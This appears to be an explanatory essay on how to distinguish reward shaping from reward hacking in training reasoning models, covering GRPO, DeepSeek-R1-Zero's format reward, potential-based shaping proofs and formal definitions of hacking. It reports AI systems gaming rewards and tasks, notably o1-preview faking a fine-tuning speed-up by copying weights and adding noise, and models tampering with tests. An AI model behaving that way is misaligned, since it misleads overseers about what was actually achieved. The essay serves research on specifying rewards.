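# Telling reward shaping apart from reward hacking in the training of reasoning models

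## Reward terms, shaping and hacking: the background

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a scoring rule assigns a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward shaping means deliberately adding extra rewards to guide or speed up learning. Reward hacking occurs when the program earns reward through behaviour that the developers would not have wanted to reward. Both occur in the training of reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

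Developers of reasoning models often reward more than correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) with one reward for a correct answer and another for placing the reasoning between tags. A model that earns the second reward may be learning a useful layout, or it may only have found an easy way to increase its reward. These are hard to tell apart because the reward rises in both cases.

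### From prompt to update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing the next action is called a policy. Training a reasoning model changes its policy to make good responses more probable.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers give the model a prompt, such as a maths problem whose answer they know. The model writes several responses, which differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A verifier, which may be a short program or a second model, checks each response and gives it a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

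The training reward is the number that the training process computes for a response. It can be a sum of several reward terms, each for a different property of the response. The intended reward, written R*, is the score the developers would give if they could measure everything they want. Nobody computes R*, and nothing in the training loop depends on it. The two rewards can differ even in school mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess received the same reward as a sound derivation. DeepSeek left proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

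How a score turns into an update depends on the algorithm. DeepSeek's is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each response with the others for the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ responses, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for response $i$ the advantage

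$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the response up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size of the advantage sets how hard. Two other parts of the algorithm hold the update back: a cap on the gain from moving a response's probability far in one go, and a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. The formula remains in use. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has the same one, with a verifier's 1 or 0 as the reward.

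Since the advantage is relative, adding the same reward to every response in the group changes nothing. If all responses receive the same total reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Rare successes receive large advantages. When 8 of 16 responses receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, each success has an advantage of 1. When only one of the 16 receives 1, its advantage is about 3.9, whether it succeeded through a real insight or a trick. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this effect among GRPO's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the rewards vary little.

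When the reward comes only at the end of a response, GRPO also gives every token in the response the same advantage, whether the token belongs to a tag, a line of algebra or the answer. This holds regardless of which part earned the reward.

### The two rewards of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, that is, a model with no training beyond continuing text, and did not first fine-tune it on worked solutions. Every question went into a fixed template. In it DeepSeek described a conversation between a user and an assistant who first thinks and then answers, and asked for the reasoning inside a pair of think tags and the answer inside a pair of answer tags. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account in *Nature*, give the reward as a plain sum:

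$$\text{Reward}_{\text{rule}} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward comes from a rule that checks the final answer against the reference, or from test cases if the answer is a computer program. The format reward is for putting the reasoning between the think tags, and the two rewards have equal weight. Guo and colleagues write that they use the tags because a clearly marked thought process is easier to interpret and to analyse afterwards. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

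The second term, the format reward, is easy to overlook, but it enters the total from which GRPO computes the advantage. In their introduction, Guo and colleagues describe the reward as resting only on the correctness of the final answer, with no constraint on the reasoning process. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a lay account in Science News, likewise describes a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. That description is compatible with the equation if one regards the tags as layout. DeepSeek asked for no particular style of reasoning, such as reflection, so that it could observe what developed without prompting.

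A small example makes this concrete. Suppose that each term pays 1 and that the group has four responses.

| Response | Accuracy reward | Format reward | Training reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, tags present | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Wrong answer, tags present | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer, no tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, no tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

With these weights, a wrong answer in the right layout earns the same total reward as a right answer in the wrong layout. When a question is so hard that every answer is wrong, the update depends only on the tags. Later in training, once every response has its tags, the format reward adds 1 to each total and 1 to the mean, so it cancels out and only correctness separates the responses.

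A simple rule can check that the tags are present, but an analyst would care whether the text between them is the reasoning that led to the answer. That is harder to check, so the format reward can differ from the corresponding part of R*.

### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known accidental exploit, which occurred in CoastRunners, a computer game about motorboat racing. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and progress around the course earns nothing directly. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and used it as the reward when training a program to play the game.

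The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit. It steered the boat in a large circle, timed to knock over each target just as it reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

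*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind review of such cases, treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. The label fits a little loosely, because the points were the game's own score and OpenAI had not added them. Still, the case shows that shaping and hacking are not opposites, since a policy may learn to hack a reward that developers have shaped. The test for any reward term is therefore whether the behaviour that earns it serves the purpose for which the developers added it. If it doesn't, the behaviour is an exploit.

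### Why the reward curve does not settle the matter

R1-Zero and the boat policy both do what their training reward reinforces. Average reward would rise over training in both runs, and someone who knew only the reward curve and the scoring rule would call both a success.

DeepSeek ran into the same difficulty with its later model DeepSeek-R1. For general questions it used a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons between answers to predict which one is more helpful. *DeepSeek-R1* plots a run in which the reward from this network rises while results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fall. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, which it defines as exploiting flaws or biases in the reward function to score highly without truly meeting the human intent behind it. It could not have detected this from the reward alone and needed a second measurement. Its experience with neural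 reward models also led it to use fixed rules on reasoning tasks. Rules are harder to exploit than a network's judgement, but they can still be exploited, as the boat's score was.

Watching the behaviour helps more, at least with the boat, because everyone knows the purpose of a race. Even there, the verdict depends on that purpose, which the behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given score has no reason to mind if it exploits a loophole, and may take this as a good sign. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. At one end is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. At the other end is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The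 move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They concede that they have no objective way to distinguish between the two types of solution.

With think tags, shaping and hacking are even harder to tell apart from behaviour alone. The format reward is meant to produce a neat pair of tags around some text, and on a quick reading the output looks the same whether or not that text contributed to the answer. In all these cases, telling the two apart also requires R*, the reward function the developers intend. Formal definitions of hacking, such as the one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, therefore compare R* with the reward function in use.

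### Exploiting a training reward and cheating on a task

People use "reward hacking" for two different phenomena, which the online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model in training learns a strategy that earns a high score, though the developers would have preferred the reward function not to give it one. The boat is an example. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in the prompt. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked models to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview rewrote the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights, simulating the effect of fine-tuning. The model gamed the running time, which was part of METR's task, so the episode can be described without reference to a training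 reward.

Exploiting a training reward and gaming a task often coincide, for instance when a model in training learns to tamper with the tests for its code and the reward reinforces this. Each can also occur without the other. If a preference model (a reward model built from people's choices between answers) overvalues the word "genuinely", the trained model will overuse that word without cheating on any task. Conversely, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that researchers have produced task gaming by training models on documents about reward hacking, and also by training with perfect outcome labels. It recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a training reward and calling cheating on a task "task gaming". This convention is more useful and matches the older literature.

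The essay's author finds it unnatural and too broad to be helpful to count any unwanted behaviour as exploitation on the grounds that every kind of training, including imitation of example texts, has an implicit reward. A better reason to doubt the distinction is the possibility of a reward seeker, a model that works out how training scores it and cares about the score for its own sake. For such a model, getting a high training reward would itself be a task to cheat at, so the distinction would nearly disappear. The author knew of no observed case of a reward seeker when writing.

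Reward hacking can be contrasted with shaping only when it means exploiting a training reward, because shaping is a change to that reward. When a deployed model cheats on a user's task, there may be no reward term behind the behaviour, and so no term to assess as shaping. The contrast in that case is with an honest attempt or an admission that the task was too hard.

It also follows that nobody can diagnose this kind of hacking from a response alone. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes it as a property of three things together: the model, the reward function used in training and the reward the developers wanted. Suppose a response has one vacuous sentence between the think tags, followed by the correct answer. If the developers rewarded tags to get readable reasoning, and training settled on the vacuous sentence because it earns the reward, the sentence is an exploit. If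 the model instead learned the habit by imitating example texts, with no reward for tags, there is no reward hacking, although the response is just as useless to an analyst. And if the developers rewarded the tags only so that a program could find where the answer begins, the response does everything they wanted from the tags.

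## Formal tests: when an added reward changes the goal

For some reward terms, we can prove in advance that adding them won't change which policies are best. Such proofs grew out of a failure with a simulated bicycle, in which the agent pursued a reward that was meant only to guide its learning. The proofs don't cover every reward term. A format reward, for example, is outside the class of safe terms. For terms outside that class, researchers have proposed definitions of hacking that compare the training reward with the intended reward R*.

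### The bicycle that circled its starting point

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent (the program that acts) to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost none when it moved away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal. The researchers had added this reward to help the agent learn, so it was shaping in the strict sense, unlike the points in the boat race, which came with the game.

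Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 for each step to the right. A step right then gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so going right and back gives a net reward of 1. An agent that repeats this forever collects more than the 100 at the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step to the left, the round trip gives −2, as it did without shaping.

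### Payments that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. Let $s$ be the agent's current state, $a$ its action and $s'$ the state that follows. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. On each step the agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward $R$, the shaping term

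$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Apart from discounting, the agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. When $F$ has this form, a policy is optimal for $R + F$ if and only if it is optimal for $R$.

The proof rests on a cancellation. Over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted shaping payments are

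$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big).$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The sum therefore collapses, or telescopes, to its two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

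If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence because it does not choose where it starts. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking. As Klassen points out, this holds for any policy, not just the best, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

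The bicycle gains nothing by circling under such a scheme. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common way of stating this. Individual steps around a loop may still give a positive shaping reward, but the total over the whole path is the same constant for every policy.

Potential-based shaping leaves the goal alone, but for some algorithms it acts as a set of initial guesses, which experience can correct. These algorithms learn a table that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Wiewiora's 2003 paper, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that adding the shaping term has the same effect on their learning as starting the table with the potentials instead of zeros. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks.

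Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only potential-based shaping terms are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves them.) For any other term, one can construct an environment in which it changes the best policy, and Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to such terms. Bahrpeyma stresses that this result only rules out a guarantee for all environments, so a term of another form may still be harmless in the one environment where a developer uses it. The developer has to examine both the term and the environment to find out.

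### A bonus on a finished response

Language-model training fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the response does. Because the episode has finite length, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ no longer goes to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that if episodes can stop in states with different potentials, this leftover term depends on where the agent stops and can alter the optimal policy. The remedy, which goes back to a 2017 paper by Grześ, is to set the potential of every end state to zero.

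Because all end states must have potential zero, shaping can reward an agent for a bad ending. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the example of an agent that fetches coffee in an office and should not break the decorations. Breaking one ends the episode and earns the agent a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. The optimal policy doesn't change, because the potentials still cancel in the sum, but the designer can't give the bad ending a lower potential than the good one.

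If the potential is zero at the end of a response, the shaping rewards over the whole response add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the prompt. This sum is the same whatever the model writes. A format reward is higher for some responses to a prompt than for others. No choice of potential can produce that difference, so a format reward is not potential-based shaping, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover the one DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

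A developer could try replacing the think-tag bonus with a potential-based version, in which the potential is 1 while the model is still writing after opening a think tag, and 0 otherwise. The model then gains 1 when it opens the tag and loses 1 when the response ends. An algorithm that assigns credit to individual tokens might learn from the early reward. But if GRPO receives only the total for each response, the term has no effect, because it adds up to zero with or without tags. Any bonus that does affect this kind of training therefore falls outside the potential-based class, which is the class guaranteed not to change the goal.

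### When the bonus only breaks ties

A bonus without a guarantee may still do no damage. Write $\mathrm{acc}(\pi)$ for the share of a policy's responses that are correct, $\mathrm{fmt}(\pi)$ for the share with the required layout, and $w$ for the weight of the format reward. The average training reward is

$$J(\pi) = \mathrm{acc}(\pi) + w\,\mathrm{fmt}(\pi).$$

Let $p$ be the highest accuracy that any policy can reach. No policy can score above $p + w$. If some policy reaches accuracy $p$ and also uses the layout every time, it scores $p + w$, and any policy that is less accurate or sometimes omits the layout scores less. The best policy under the training reward is therefore also a best policy for accuracy alone, for any positive weight $w$. The bonus only breaks ties among the most accurate policies. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) states a similar result for small bonuses as a formal proposition,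 the "tie-breaker effect", and gives format as an example.

For think tags the condition seems easy to meet, since a model can put tags around any reasoning it would have written without them. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of training for mathematical reasoning, provides some practical support for this. It reports that simple additive format rewards often gave the best performance, and that more complicated ones could reduce accuracy. One rule, meant to stop the model from running on into gibberish, allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final answer and could make training collapse early. Such a rule restricts what the model can write, so it is more likely than a pair of tags to compete with correctness.

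However, the tie-breaking argument is about the best policy, and a model in training may be far from it. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about long videos and can take actions over several turns to look at particular frames. When the developers tried a format reward, the model quickly learned to avoid these actions. The format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, and the model could safely earn it by answering immediately, even with a random guess, while attempting an action risked a format error and a reward of zero. A correct, well-formed response that used the actions would have earned at least as much, but the model had stopped exploring the behaviour that might have led to it. The developers dropped the format reward.

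Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give a small mathematical model of this competition. Training pays 1 for a correct answer and 1 for some auxiliary property, such as brevity. The language model can choose an easy behaviour, which always earns the auxiliary reward and is correct with probability $\eta$. Or it can make a serious attempt, which is correct with probability $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$ and earns the auxiliary reward with probability $\eta$. So $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ how often a serious attempt succeeds when it doesn't earn both. The easy behaviour earns more on average, by

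$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

In one of their simulations, Li and colleagues use $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. With these values, the serious attempt is correct 91 percent of the time and earns 1.01 on average, while the easy behaviour earns 1.10 despite being correct only 10 percent of the time. Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update then leads to the easy behaviour from any starting point, even one that favours the serious attempt.

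If the auxiliary reward has weight $w$ instead of 1, the same calculation gives the easy behaviour a lead of $(1-\eta)(w-\rho)$. When $\eta$ is close to 1, a single response nearly always satisfies both rewards, so the lead disappears whatever the weight, as in the tie-breaking case. When $\eta$ is low, the easy behaviour earns more reward on every question where $\rho$ is smaller than $w$. Even a weight of 0.1 is enough to favour the easy behaviour on questions that a serious attempt would solve less than one time in ten.

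Li and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-4B with a correctness reward and a brevity reward. When they added the two together, the model got at least one of four attempts right on 22.0 percent of problems. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the figure was 58.1 percent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes the same failure with a format reward, which a model earned while getting the problem wrong. It also recommends giving the added reward only when the answer is correct.

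### Hackable pairs of rewards

The theorem of Ng and colleagues compares optimal policies. Training seldom reaches one, so a definition of hacking should also cover the policies along the way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition; their paper also appeared as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average return under the training reward and $J^*(\pi)$ its average return under R*. The two rewards form a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

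$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ could therefore raise the training reward but result in a worse policy under R*. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count as conflicts, so a training reward may give two policies equal value even when R* ranks one above the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because a plan that earns the robot more never leaves the owner worse off. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. Whether a reward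 can safely leave things out therefore depends on how much the missing things are worth together.

The robot in this example either cleans each room or doesn't, which gives eight possible policies. The paper's main result covers the set of all policies, including those that choose at random. On that set, the two rewards in an unhackable pair must rank all policies in exactly the same order, or at least one of them must be the same for every policy and so provide no training signal. The abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem allows both cases.

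If policies can toss a coin at the start of each episode, two non-constant rewards that are unhackable must order all policies alike. The proof uses a biased coin to choose between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Random choice matters here because adjusting the bias gives every average return between the worst and the best. Any other policy therefore does as well under the training reward as a mixture that follows the best policy with some probability $\alpha$, and as well under R* as a mixture that follows it with some probability $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the chosen policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be equal for every policy, which gives the same ordering under both rewards.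 Skalse and colleagues extend the result, with a longer proof, to policies that choose at random at each step.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that already earn nearly the highest training reward, or only those that act almost without randomness. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always a non-constant training reward that is unhackable and not equivalent to R*. A language model is closer to the unfavourable, infinite case, since training can change its token probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts.

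If nearly every imperfect reward is hackable, knowing that a reward is hackable helps little in judging any particular run. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition "arguably too strict". A single conflict makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if it involves a behaviour that training would never discover. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that the dishwashing reward would undervalue that. Training with a hackable pair may therefore involve no hacking, though only an unhackable pair guarantees this.

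### Two policies and three intentions

The definition is more useful for comparing particular policies. Suppose the training reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for using the required tags. Policy A answers 50 percent of questions correctly and never uses the tags. Policy B answers 45 percent correctly and always uses them. The table shows both policies' scores under the training reward and under three versions of R*. For the last version, suppose also that B writes nothing of substance between its tags.

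| Scoring rule | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward: accuracy + 0.1 × tags | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| R* = accuracy | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| R* = accuracy + 0.1 × tags | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| R* = accuracy + 0.1 × tags that contain the reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |

If the developers care only about accuracy, the pair is hackable, and a run that moves from A to B has raised the training reward while lowering accuracy. If they value the tags at 0.1 in their own right, the training reward and R* are the same function and cannot conflict. The run has then given up five points of accuracy for a layout the developers consider worth the loss. If they wanted the tags for the reasoning inside, and B's tags are empty, the training reward and R* conflict again.

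The two policies and the training reward are the same in every row. Only what the developers want differs, and this determines whether the change in policy counts as hacking. Li and colleagues find the same dependence in their model. If R* is correctness alone, the drift to the easy behaviour counts as hacking whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If R* also gives the auxiliary property some weight, the drift counts as hacking only when $\rho$ times the weight of correctness exceeds the weight of the auxiliary property. Below that point, the developers should prefer the easy behaviour, given what they say they value.

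If the developers value tags on every response at $v$, policy B is worth $0.45 + v$ to them and policy A is worth 0.50. The conflict exists if $v$ is below 0.05 and disappears if $v$ is above it. The developers therefore don't need an exact weight. They only have to decide whether tags on every response are worth more to them than five percentage points of accuracy.

The example is invented, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports a mild counterpart. Among three runs it compares, the one that gave a reward of 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers had the highest peak training reward but the lowest peak rate of exact answers, by up to 1.4 percentage points.

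### Worse than before training

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that the definition by Skalse and colleagues is too restrictive to separate good training rewards from bad ones. It says a better definition should exclude rewards that were never a reasonable stand-in for R*. Training a model on the negative of R*, for example, would give terrible results, but few people would call that hacking. The definition should also include a threshold, because a mediocre result after training isn't necessarily a hack.

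They meet both requirements by bringing in a base policy, which stands for ordinary behaviour before optimisation. For a language model this can be the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A training reward $R$ is a correlated proxy if, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, its correlation with R* is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R}\cdot\frac{R^* - J^*(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{R^*}}\right] = r > 0.$$

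Here $J$ and $J^*$ are scaled so that they are averages per step, and the two $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimised for such a proxy, does worse than the base policy by the developers' own standard:

$$J^*(\pi) < J^*(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. R* is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the training reward is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. The optimised policy makes autonomous cars block the motorway on-ramps. Average speed rises because traffic on the motorway moves freely, but the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The base policy scored −2,280 on R*, and the optimised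 policy scored −57,380. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other environments, including an insulin controller and a language model trained on a learned reward.

Unlike the definition of a hackable pair, this one requires a starting policy and an actual decline in R*. Suppose that R* is accuracy in the example of policies A and B, and that the base policy is correct 30 percent of the time. The training reward correlates with accuracy, since accuracy makes up most of it. A run that ends at B has improved accuracy from 30 to 45 percent, so it has not hacked the reward in this sense, although the two rewards are a hackable pair. If training had started from A, ending at B would count as a hack, because accuracy would have dropped from 50 to 45 percent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in one of its proofs and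 calls it less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

It also suggests why hacking happens. The correlation holds for behaviour the base policy shows, and optimisation leads away from that behaviour. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the designer of the speed reward had no reason to consider it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in R* that gets worse as the policy moves away from the base policy, and they recommend a penalty on that distance. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy also discourages this movement, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a different measure of distance that penalises very unusual behaviour more heavily.

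For format rewards, the threshold can miss exploits. A run can raise accuracy from 30 to 45 percent while the model learns to fill its tags with an empty sentence. If R* gives the content of the tags a small weight, the total still ends up above the base policy's, and the definition doesn't count the exploit as hacking. The definition also fails if R* is accuracy and the questions are so hard that the base policy never answers one correctly. R* is then zero throughout, so there is no correlation to compute and no lower score to fall to. A model that collects format points while failing every question wouldn't count as hacking, although this is one of the cases where the bonus is most misleading. The definition is therefore better applied to a whole run, and a single reward term is better judged by comparing policies directly, as in the table.

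### If the intention is vague

Both definitions take R* as given. A sceptic can object that developers rarely know in detail what they want until they see what a model does, and that they can change their minds afterwards. A team that ends up with policy B could claim that it had valued the tags at 0.1 all along, which would reclassify a hack as successful shaping. The classification seems meaningless if the people who made the reward can also change R*.

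Stated intentions are incomplete. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) observes that a task description tells an agent what to do without listing everything it may or may not do, which leaves a grey area. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a prompt a "lossy projection" of what the user has in mind, because it leaves out unstated requirements and options that the user has already rejected. Both works deal with tasks set in words, but a reward function leaves things out in the same way. People who agree that a behaviour was unintended may still disagree about what went wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward from an environment with too few constraints, but concedes that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy".

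The best reply is that developers need only a small part of R* to reach a verdict. To compare A with B, they only have to decide how the tags weigh against five points of accuracy. Often every credible version of R* leads to the same answer. The developers of a video system didn't want random guesses, and nobody who uses average speed to measure traffic wants cars stranded on a ramp. A vague R* can settle these cases, just as people can tell that a man with a full head of hair isn't bald without knowing exactly where baldness begins.

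Developers can write down the purpose of a reward term before the run and keep that version. If they realize in good faith from the results that they want something else, they can score the old and new policies under both versions of R* and report both verdicts. Policy B may then be a hack under the original version and acceptable under the revised one, without contradiction.

Some cases will remain undecided. If the developers cannot say whether tags on every response are worth five points of accuracy, it is also undecided whether policy B is a hack, and they cannot settle it by measuring B further.

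## Writing down what a format reward is for and setting its size

Whether policy B hacked its reward depended on what the developers wanted from the tags. They can settle this before training by writing down what each reward term is for, what behaviour would earn it without serving that purpose, and when they will remove it. They should also record each term's weight, although under GRPO the same weight can have a large effect on one question and a small one on another.

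### Three purposes and their exploits

Developers may add a format reward so that the verifier can find the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* asks for the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed form, such as inside a box, so that a rule can check it reliably. This requirement is separate from the think tags, and it serves its purpose if the verifier reads the answer the model settled on. A model would exploit the reward by using a layout that misleads the verifier, such as putting several candidate answers in the box when the verifier accepts any match. A wrong answer in the box or an empty pair of think tags does not exploit this reward, because neither stops the verifier from reading the model's answer.

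Developers may also want the layout for its own sake. *LMM-R1* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which trains a small model to reason about images and text, rewards think tags because readers need them to follow the reasoning and judge its quality. Given that purpose, a stock sentence between the tags is an exploit, as in the earlier example.

The remaining purpose of a format reward is to get a weak model started. If a base model rarely puts an answer where the verifier can find it, the accuracy reward is nearly always zero and training has little to reinforce. A format reward gives the model something it can improve at, and it has worked if correct answers then become more frequent. If the model earns the format reward for many steps while accuracy stays flat, it is exploiting the reward.

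A single reward can have several purposes. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a model on questions about what characters in stories believe. They give two reasons for their tags, which are to make the answer easy to extract and to make the model easier to interpret. The record needs an entry for each purpose, because a response can serve one and not the other. It might look like this:

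| Purpose | Served when | Earned emptily by | Remove when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier finds the answer | The program reads the answer the model settled on | Several answers in the answer field | The program can find answers anywhere |
| People can read the reasoning | The text between the tags leads to the answer | A stock sentence between the tags | The layout persists without the reward |
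| A weak model gets started | Correct answers become more frequent | Well-formed guesses at flat accuracy | Most groups contain a correct answer |

Once every response has the tags, the format reward cancels out, but removing it still matters because it takes effect again whenever a response omits them. If eight responses are all wrong and seven have the tags, GRPO gives the one without them an advantage of −2.65. Developers who want readable output will welcome that pressure, but it is no longer needed if the reward was only meant to get the model started.

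### Bonus, gate and penalty

The simplest way to combine format with accuracy is to add a format bonus to the accuracy reward, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the two rewards had the same weight, although some later accounts say that DeepSeek-R1 used a weight of 0.1 for format. With a bonus, a model can learn the layout even if it fails every question. If the verifier can find answers outside the required place, a correct answer in the wrong layout keeps its accuracy reward.

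The weight of a bonus only means something relative to the other rewards. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a format reward of 1 or 0. For questions with a checkable answer, the accuracy reward is also 1 or 0. For open-ended questions, a reward model gives a score between −5 and 5, so the format reward's range is only a tenth as wide. A bonus can also outweigh the main reward. In *TwiSTAR*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a product recommendation model using a ranking score between 0 and 1 plus a bonus for a valid sequence of tool calls. On one of their test sets, the ranking score averages about 0.05. A bonus of 0.1 would look small on that scale but would be twice the average ranking score.

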